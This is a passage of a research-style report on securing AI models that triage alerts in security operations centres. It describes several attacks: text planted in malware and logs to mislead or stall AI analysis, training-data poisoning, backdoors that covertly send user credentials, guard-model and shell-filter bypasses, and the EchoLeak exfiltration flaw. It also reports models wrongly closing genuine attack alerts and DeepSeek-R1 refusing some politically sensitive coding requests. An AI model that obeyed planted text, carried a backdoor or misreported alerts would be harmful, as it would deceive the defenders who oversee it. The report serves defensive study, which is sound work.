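Some later samples are meant to stop the analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs, and links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages reporting technical failures. They are formatted like the analysis tool's own prompt to make a model give up or refuse the task. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes another case, in which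 text at the top of a file may provoke a refusal before the model reaches the malicious code. Hugging Face's staff ran into the same problem without an attacker intending it.

None of these reports identifies a SOC that the text misled. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the fake messages cause analysis tools to misinterpret the program or abort. SentinelLABS describes the messages' purpose but reports no test of whether they work.

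### Planted text in 48 conditions

Pandey and Bhujang ran such a test on logs instead of malware and published it in May 2026. They assumed an outside attacker with no password, who knows that some model will read the logs but does not know its prompt. In each condition, gpt-4o-mini, a small and now rather old OpenAI model, processed 200 synthetic log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, and each of those had text planted in one field that an attacker could control.

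The model had one of three tasks: label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers combined these tasks with four types of planted text and four levels of defence, for 48 conditions. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions and text disguised as encoded data almost always failed. The two types that often worked were false claims of authority, as if a senior colleague had already cleared the activity, and text that imitated the structure of the prompt, so that the attacker's words looked like a finished analysis.

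The structured prompt in the table marks where each field begins and ends, and labels the contents as untrusted data. The last two defences combine this prompt with either a filter that removes suspicious phrases or an output restricted to set labels and prepared sentences. The figures are attack success rates, and the last column is the average across all four types of text and all three tasks.

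| Defence | False authority, labels | Imitated structure, labels | False authority, summaries | Imitated structure, summaries | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompt | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Structured prompt and phrase filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Structured prompt and set outputs | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 11.8% |

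The overall averages make the results look better than they are, because half the attacks they include hardly ever worked. For the two types that did work, the average success rate across the three tasks fell from about half with no defence to just under a quarter with the last defence.

Limiting the output to set labels raised the success rate of false authority claims from 15% with the structured prompt alone to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice pushes a model partly swayed by the claim towards "benign". They did not test this, and it fits their method poorly, because they describe restricting the output after the model had produced it. Forcing hedged answers into a fixed label may account for some of the difference. A filter that accepts only valid labels would have passed all of the roughly 40 wrong ones, because "benign" is a valid label.

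The 96% success rate for summaries is a bigger problem for output filtering. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the summary left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. They separately counted explicit "benign" labels and found none in the same condition, so a filter looking for that label would have caught none of these summaries. The one summary they quote does call the traffic benign in passing, so a looser search for the word might have caught a few, but it would have missed any that said nothing about the attack.

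The experiment also shows how quickly such tests go out of date. The researchers' simulator, built from earlier published results, predicted that direct commands would cause an undefended model to mislabel 92% of attacks, but the real figure was zero.

### Plausible explanations

Newer models also resist planted commands, but plausible excuses still mislead them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's published designs, and had models decide which alerts to close. Planted instructions made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, close the alert for one attack it would otherwise have kept open. They had no such effect on Gemini 4.

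Canale then had another model invent an innocent explanation for each attack, such as authorised maintenance, and put it in the fields that the attacker controlled. The attacking model saw the verdict and could try again. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of the 28 attacks without any planted text. With planted text, it closed 17% of the remaining 24 at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46. It closed 22% of the remaining 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts.

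A real attacker would rarely learn whether the SOC had closed an alert, so the first-attempt figures are more realistic, although they cover only 24 and 27 attacks. Both models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, but this does little against a false explanation, which can mislead a model without containing any commands. Companies do carry out maintenance at two in the morning, and a model that ignored every mention of it would raise many false alarms.

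Both models also made many mistakes without misleading evidence from an attacker. In a separate run with no invented explanations, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. This left analysts with no alert to open for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found.

### Whether the filter should see the evidence

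Suppose the request at 02:14 includes an explanation of this kind, and the SOC's model leaves the request out of its summary. A filter can notice the omission only if it also reads the log, but the log contains the attacker's explanation, which may mislead the filter too. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

Even the evidence that the model collected may not be enough for the filter. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eleven models investigated intrusions reconstructed from published reports of real ones, and had to cite log records for each finding. On average, their searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could establish, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. A filter that reread everything the model had retrieved could at best raise the second figure to 44.3%, and would have to run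 its own searches to find the rest. Stronger models miss less evidence. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra's searches found enough for 80.3% of the actions.

A search that finds nothing can mislead a model as much as planted text can. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five common ways of organising a model's work on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an older model, and could search a working SIEM. Each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88%, as though an empty result meant nothing had happened. A SIEM query that covers the wrong hours could lead to the same mistake.

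Having the model check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. With one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. With another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one model investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing the case. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack.

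The separate review probably contributes less to this than the design suggests. All 31 times the judge overruled the investigator, it correctly cancelled a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. In a smaller test, the investigator alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. The improvement seems to come mostly from the investigation itself. AIDA records a search that finds nothing as an open question, and it searches about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

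In a second scenario, the investigator searched too narrowly and missed an attack. The other two models agreed with it because they had the same incomplete evidence. None of the tests included planted text, so AIDA's resistance to it is unknown.

### Citations and omissions

One remedy is to make the model show its evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that a summary nobody can trace to log lines is "neat enough to circulate, and unsafe when someone has to act on it". Pandey and Bhujang would require the model to cite the specific fields behind any benign judgement. A fixed check could then confirm that each cited record exists and matches the model's description.

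This check catches invented evidence, which may no longer be the main problem. In Canale's tests, no answer cited an event that was missing from the evidence. When an alert concerned a real attack, more than half of the cited events were part of that attack, yet the models still closed many of those alerts.

A citation can also be genuine but not enough to prove the claim. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, about 70% of the attackers' actions could be established only by combining at least two records. For instance, one record might show that process 4120 created a file, while a separate record is needed to identify the program running as process 4120.

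Checking a summary's citations doesn't reveal what the summary omits. To find omissions, the filter has to start from the records and check them against the summary. In the SQL injection case, a short program could list every request that the firewall let through and hold the summary until the summary accounted for each one. Most of the 17,000 events in a log like Hugging Face's need no mention, so the team would have to decide beforehand which kinds of record always need explaining.

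### Fields the attacker cannot write

That program does not need to read the attacker's text. The firewall itself records when each request arrived, whether it let the request through and how large the reply was. A filter can use these fields alone to establish that one request succeeded and received an unusually large reply. This looks like the best way around the dilemma, at least for questions that can be answered from such fields.

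Manivannan and Alharthi divide cloud records into fields that the cloud provider derives and fields that the client supplies. Their prototype uses only the provider's fields to decide which events belong together. They also specify how to handle the client's text: shorten it, neutralise its special characters, mark it as data, and keep the raw text out of any code that links events. They have not built or tested this handling.

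They insist that suspicious text should still appear in the report, because suppressing evidence "is its own failure". Such text is also one of the clearer signs of an attack, since honest visitors do not normally leave messages for a company's security model. A filter such as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer might delete it.

Marking the text is not enough alone. When Pandey and Bhujang used a structured prompt, attacks that imitated structure still succeeded in 75% of summaries. Cleaning the text more thoroughly may work better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading records led agents that manage IT systems to compromise their own servers. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked those attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

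Trusted fields also have limits. If an attacker logs in with an employee's stolen password, the provider correctly records the employee's account, even though the employee didn't log in. An attacker who completely controls a computer may be able to forge every field it reports. The filter then needs a second source, such as the network equipment that carried the computer's traffic.

### A detector that does not read excuses

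Conventional detectors can supply that second opinion. They match patterns or score unusual behaviour, so a sentence about maintenance usually doesn't affect their results. Schneier on Security notes that pattern rules and behavioural checks still work on the spyware that contains the forbidden text.

Canale tested a design in which rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go directly to analysts. Gemini 4 sees only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, and all of them reached analysts too, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The attacker with invented explanations targeted seven of the 25 and hid none. In two of those cases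 Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but the attack had set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

On three fresh periods, four of the 23 attacks that depended on the model disappeared. The confidence rule also fails if the model's stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right. A SOC that keeps its data in-house might replace Gemini 4 with a small model it has trained itself. Canale tested this. One version stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer and hid 15 of the 25 attacks. A version with twice as much training hid none, but let through more false alarms.

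The detectors also miss attacks. Canale's design detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules covered, but only 17% of other attacks. The pattern-based scanners on VirusTotal still missed the Gaslight program a month after its upload, and Apple's own rule recognised only that exact file.

Simple rules can still do surprisingly well. In Tsegai and colleagues' main sample, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught slightly more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and it would not hold in most networks, but it is a reason to compare any model with a simple rule before trusting the model to close alerts.

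### Before the SOC closes an alert

A person could approve every closure. In Canale's simulation, the system contained 32 attacks when a person checked every alert, compared with 17 when it acted on the model's verdicts. But checking every alert took 76 reviews a day instead of six, and the median time to contain an attack rose from 9 minutes to 29. Aljumaily and colleagues' simulated reviewer tired after many requests, which suggests that the quality of those 76 reviews might decline.

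An analyst who reads only the summary is in the same position as a filter that does. For alerts about serious attacks, Pandey and Bhujang would treat the model's output as advice and let it recommend doing nothing only if a program can check the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues keep a full record of each investigation for the analyst, including the challenges and any gaps in the evidence, but they have not measured whether analysts use it to overrule the system.

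A team could reserve most of its reviews for cases where the summary and the trusted fields disagree, such as the SQL injection alert. The analyst would see the time of the one request the firewall let through and the size of the database's reply next to the statement that the firewall had blocked the attack.

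## When the model's weights may be compromised

The model's summary of the SQL injection alert could be wrong even if the attacker wrote nothing misleading and the model had every record it needed. Someone may have trained the model to misjudge that kind of alert.

### What a backdoor is

Microsoft distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in the model's files, where it runs when somebody loads them. Malware scanners look for this. An attacker can also create a backdoor by training a conditional instruction into the weights, the large tables of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A malware scanner won't find the backdoor because the weights contain no code.

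*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a backdoored model as following two policies. The model follows the attacker's policy if the input contains a trigger and its normal policy otherwise. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, but researchers have also used dates and topics.

Ordinary tests measure only a backdoored model's normal behavior, unless they happen to include the trigger. A SOC could run a year of old alerts through the model and get excellent results because none of them contained the trigger phrase.

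*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to make an extra tool call under a certain condition, sending the user's login credentials to an outside address. The models' replies never mentioned the call. On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger model averaged within a point of the original. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy also did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones that had the same training without the poisoned examples. Benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary use, where these models behaved normally.

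### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems, by editing public web pages that the model learns from. Earlier research assumed the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For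 a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The planted behaviour was limited to writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. In an incident summary, it would alert the analyst at once. In separate experiments, the researchers poisoned the later training of existing models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

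Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training one model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German slowly weakened. They also did not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that size does not protect a model from poisoning, but weak evidence that an outsider could make a SOC's model close chosen alerts.

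A model's developer, or anyone who modifies the model and publishes the result, has far more control over it than someone who edits web pages. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other people quickly repackage popular models in compressed versions, which many users run. A SOC can compare the hash of its download with the one the developer published. A match rules out later changes to the file, but it doesn't show that the developer can be trusted.

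### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It relies on several signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, it often reproduced these examples, trigger included.
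- The trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the rest. The parts of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- The trigger makes the output less random, because the model is now heading for one particular kind of answer.
- Partial or altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact text.

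The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings, and extracts the fragments that recur. It then places each candidate fragment x in front of several ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × usual answer)

Here "attention" is how much the prompt attends to the fragment, "randomness" is how unpredictable the output is, and "usual answer" is how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between them. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

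The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They planted the backdoors in 45 of these themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face.

| Models scanned | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The lack of false alarms is limited evidence that the scanner rarely raises them, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

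The last step also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. For the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how alike the model's answers became, and for the code it counted security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest others could write further measures. A SOC would need a measure for wrongly closed alerts, which requires alerts whose correct verdict it already knows.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. According to the paper, the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger.

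Later work supports the concern about context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, which a person could express in countless ways. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the subject, and that text would not have triggered the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise that models leak their triggers, but with simpler sampling than Microsoft's. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer this kind of trigger from a known planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

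### Other ways to examine the weights

A team can also look for a backdoor by analysing the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger this way for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but in two models that are tiny by current standards. In eight models trained with an added penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the weights but no longer ranked first overall. Khilar explains this failure but does not fix it.

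Pallakonda and colleagues made their models' output much more random and gave them ordinary prompts. At the highest setting, the planted tool call appeared in 2% to 4% of cases, while clean models never produced it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew which call to look for. They also compared each suspect model's weights with those of a clean model that had gone through the same training, and found that the suspect's weights had moved further from the original. A large model repository could do this if it knew the training recipe, but a SOC usually couldn't.

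A SOC that runs its own model can also read the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes have almost perfectly distinguished when backdoored models were about to misbehave from when they were operating normally. The review also reports that specialised retraining can weaken a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, but that ordinary safety training does not do so reliably. Researchers got these results on models they had backdoored themselves, so they may not carry over to a backdoor that a capable attacker has tried to hide.

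### Biased and careless models

A model can behave worse under particular conditions even if nobody planned it. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

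CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with each of 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, and ran every combination five times, making 30,250 requests. The descriptions had no bearing on the programming. The company ran the full model, with 671 billion parameters, outside DeepSeek's app so that any filters in the app could not affect the results. Another language model graded the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

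With no description of the customer, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the absolute difference is about eight percentage points, or about 20 more flawed programs among the 250 answers produced for each description. With 121 descriptions to compare, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and this pattern fits a political explanation better than it fits chance.

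The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer before it refused. Western models almost never refused.

CrowdStrike lacks the information to explain the difference, but it doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment.

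The 19% shows that a model can make mistakes without any political or planted trigger. For a filter, a flaw in a script is equally harmful whatever its cause, but the cause affects how a team can find the problem. Bias responds to ordinary features of the work, so a team can test for it by changing those features. A company in Taiwan, for example, could run its old alerts with its real name and location, run them again with invented ones, and compare the verdicts. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no such test would include.

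### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed that it had used the model to investigate its intruder. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

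The findings on GLM-5.2's security were mixed. Its safeguards let it help develop attacks on computer systems, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with. This permissiveness was part of why the model was useful to Hugging Face. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack through planted instructions, and harder to jailbreak, than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. For a SOC, resistance to hijacking matters more than resistance to jailbreaking, because attackers write part of what its model reads.

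None of CAISI's key findings concerns backdoors, so they are not evidence for or against a backdoor in the model. Resistance to instructions planted in its input is also no evidence either way, because a backdoored model could ignore all such instructions and still respond to its own trigger.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that any named Chinese open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor. Some commentary can suggest otherwise. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, calls poisoned models an established problem and cites a count of more than 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face. But that count covers models from all countries, and a suspicious file is not the same as a backdoor in a model's weights. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring because the published scanners have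 narrow limits. The largest model Microsoft tested its scanner on had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees make the fullest case for restriction in a joint report published on November 20, 2026. In the foreword, they compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The report also finds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, a description that fits a backdoor.

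The report is also relevant to GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is on a US government list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions, and an annex discusses Zhipu's connection with the Chinese military's cyber force. The foreword names no model with a proven backdoor, but the report has a classified annex, so the chairs may know more than they can publish.

Much of the chairs' argument is about other dangers. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, puts commercial dependence in its title. The foreword also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable hacking model for a few thousand dollars. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Z.ai and five other developers of copying American models' abilities by collecting the models'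 outputs. These charges are serious, but they have little bearing on whether a particular set of weights would sabotage a SOC that runs it.

The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies using Chinese models. A separate bill that Congress was considering in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

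In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but opposes judging models by country. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using the model that helped it investigate an attack by American models. Sherman wants policymakers to compare the risks and benefits of particular uses, with evidence from professional network defenders. The chairs' proposal for American alternatives partly answers this, but it doesn't help defenders who are attacked before those alternatives exist.

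Fedasiuk takes a position between the two. Chinese companies have a legal duty to assist their country's intelligence services, and an application that sends requests to servers in China exposes their contents. Running the weights locally avoids this exposure. Fedasiuk argues that a general ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable, because dozens of sites host copies, and would also cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no connection to the Chinese state. Fedasiuk considers minimum security standards and disclosure of a model's origin more practical, but concedes that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

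For a SOC, the model's origin affects how likely a backdoor is and who might use it, while the controls around the model affect how much harm it could do. A company that expects attacks from Chinese intelligence has good reason to avoid a model from a developer with alleged military ties, even without proof of a backdoor. If the model only summarises logs on an isolated machine, the controls matter more than the country of origin. This becomes less true as the model gains authority, because it depends on the filter recognising the harm.

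### What an output filter could catch

A filter has a good chance of catching a backdoor that makes the model do something conspicuous. An allowlist of destinations blocks the model from sending case data to an unfamiliar address, even if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor. The filter likewise blocks forbidden commands, such as deleting the firewall's log. If the gateway holds the tools' passwords, as in GitHub's design, the model also has access to fewer secrets.

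Pallakonda and colleagues tested a more flexible monitor on 10,007 tool calls. A small classifier checked every call for danger. If it rated a call critical, a language model then read the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified the call. The classifier alone caught every planted call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the language model reduced that to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every planted call.

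All the planted calls used the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor recognised that one command consistently. The false alarm rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. It would probably be higher in a SOC, where legitimate work such as isolating a server or disabling an account looks dangerous. A filter that read only the model's replies would have missed every planted call, because the replies mentioned only the work the user had requested.

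A subtle flaw in a script is harder to catch because the script does what the analyst asked. Suppose the model writes a script to collect evidence from staff laptops but leaves out a check on who may connect to it. The address, command and format are correct. Code scanners and tests can find familiar kinds of flaw, planted or accidental. But if a fifth of a model's scripts contain flaws anyway, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1, one more would be no reason to suspect sabotage.

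A backdoor that rarely caused a wrong verdict would be the hardest to recognise. Gemini 4 wrongly closed many genuine alerts in Canale's simulation, and nobody had planted that behaviour. If a backdoored model wrongly closed one more genuine alert, the analyst would see an ordinary mistake with a plausible explanation, and the model's average accuracy would hardly change. The attacker might also be able to deliver the trigger in the log itself, and a filter cannot remove a trigger that its designers do not know about.

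The best protection is a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, comparing the model's summary of the SQL injection alert with the firewall's own records would show that the summary was false, whether the cause was a mistake, a misleading log entry or a backdoor. Such a check covers only the facts that somebody thought to include in it.

For other verdicts, a team could have a second model from an unrelated developer review the alerts that the first one closes. The two models might make the same mistakes, but they are unlikely to share a backdoor. The team would have to check what the second model is based on, since it could be a renamed version of the first. The second model would also have to review every closed alert. If it reviewed a random 5% to save time, it would have a 95% chance of missing a single alert that the backdoor had closed.

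## Known bypasses and the theoretical limits of filtering

Even a guard model that reviews every closed alert will make mistakes, and an attacker who learns what they are can exploit them. Researchers, vendors and official bodies have documented many failures of filters on language models. Few of these failures involve security tools, but most have one of five causes, all of which could arise in a SOC.

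| Cause | Example in a SOC | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and the receiving program read the same text differently | A script looks harmless to the filter but deletes files when the server runs it | Parse the text as the receiver does, and send on the parsed version |
| The harm is spread over several acceptable outputs | A suppression rule for an account, followed by a change that gives the account more access | Judge each output together with the earlier ones |
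| The harm depends on facts the filter lacks | A request to isolate a server whose standby is down for maintenance | Look up the facts, or limit what the action can do |
| Somebody persuades the guard model | A log entry falsely states that a manager approved a change, and the guard believes it | Back the guard up with fixed checks |
| The output takes a route that nobody inspects | A chat program fetches an image whose address contains case data | Close the route or inspect it |

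### Programs that read text differently from the filter

Adversa AI, a security company, examined 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate computers. The agents run commands through Bash, a command-line program used on many servers, and rely on filters to stop dangerous ones. An attacker could bypass the filters in ten of the 11 agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Many of the filters searched the command's text for forbidden patterns, but Bash rewrites parts of a command before running it, so the command that ran could differ from the one the filter had checked.

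Filters that first split a command into its parts did better but still missed some bypasses. Of the agents tested, only Continue blocked every bypass, by putting each command through several separate checks.

Rebuilding each SIEM query from its parsed form largely avoids this problem. Scripts are harder to check, so it is safer to let the model choose from scripts the team has already written and supply only the values, such as a laptop's name.

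### Split harm, missing facts and persuaded guards

Splitting up a harmful request works best against a filter that judges each message alone. Chatbot providers struggle with this because one person can spread requests over several conversations or accounts. A SOC is in a better position because it can send every tool call through one gateway and record them all. The record has to span multiple cases, since the model might write a suppression rule for an account in one case and widen that account's access days later in another.

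OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss fully developed attacks. The most effective attacks now resemble the way fraudsters deceive people. To recognise one, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. Giving the filter a longer record does not help if the missing fact lies outside that record.

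OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its computer system limits the size of a refund whatever the employee believes. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send an outside party something it learned in a conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. OpenAI describes an attacker as needing a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. A SOC's model has to read attackers' text, so the SOC cannot remove the source, but it can restrict the sinks.

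Guard models have another weakness because they are also language models reading text that an attacker may have written. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that retraining a guard greatly reduced one way of deceiving it but did not eliminate it, and advises operators never to act on a guard's verdict alone.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case of an uninspected route is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's documents. Microsoft and Aim Security, which found the flaw, announced it on June 11, 2025. According to the official description, reproduced in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711*, an unauthorised attacker could use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. An outsider could trigger this by sending an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

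Copilot could reach a great deal of data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents.

Several kinds of protection failed:

- Copilot did not adequately separate an outsider's text from trusted internal material.
- Its permission rules did not prevent the leak. Copilot was entitled to read the documents on the employee's behalf, and the email turned that access to the attacker's advantage.
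- According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), the attack also got around the content security policy, which restricts the outside addresses a page may contact.

According to the vulnerability database GCVE, Microsoft classified the flaw as a failure to make output safe before another component processes it, which is close to what OWASP calls improper output handling. Although the attack arrived as input, this classification places the flaw on the output side, where a semantic firewall would sit.

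Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In May 2026, Microsoft published an advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), about another flaw that could disclose information from Copilot. That flaw may have had a different cause.

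*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The data left from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The attack was a demonstration, and there is no evidence of real victims.

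A gateway that checks only tool calls would miss a leak through the program that displays the model's answer. The team therefore needs a list of every program that acts on the model's output, including chat windows and ticketing systems. Running the model in-house helps because requests to outside addresses then come from the company's own machines, where an ordinary network firewall can block them.

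### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Companies can fix a published flaw, but attackers then adapt to the fix. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer also lost its perfect score under stronger attacks.

Since then, defences that keep the final decision outside the model have generally held up better, though the tests are small. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had tested designs such as CaMeL and FIDES mostly with fixed sets of attacks, which had also made the defences that later failed look strong. The paper therefore tests Progent, in which ordinary code checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may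 do. The tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

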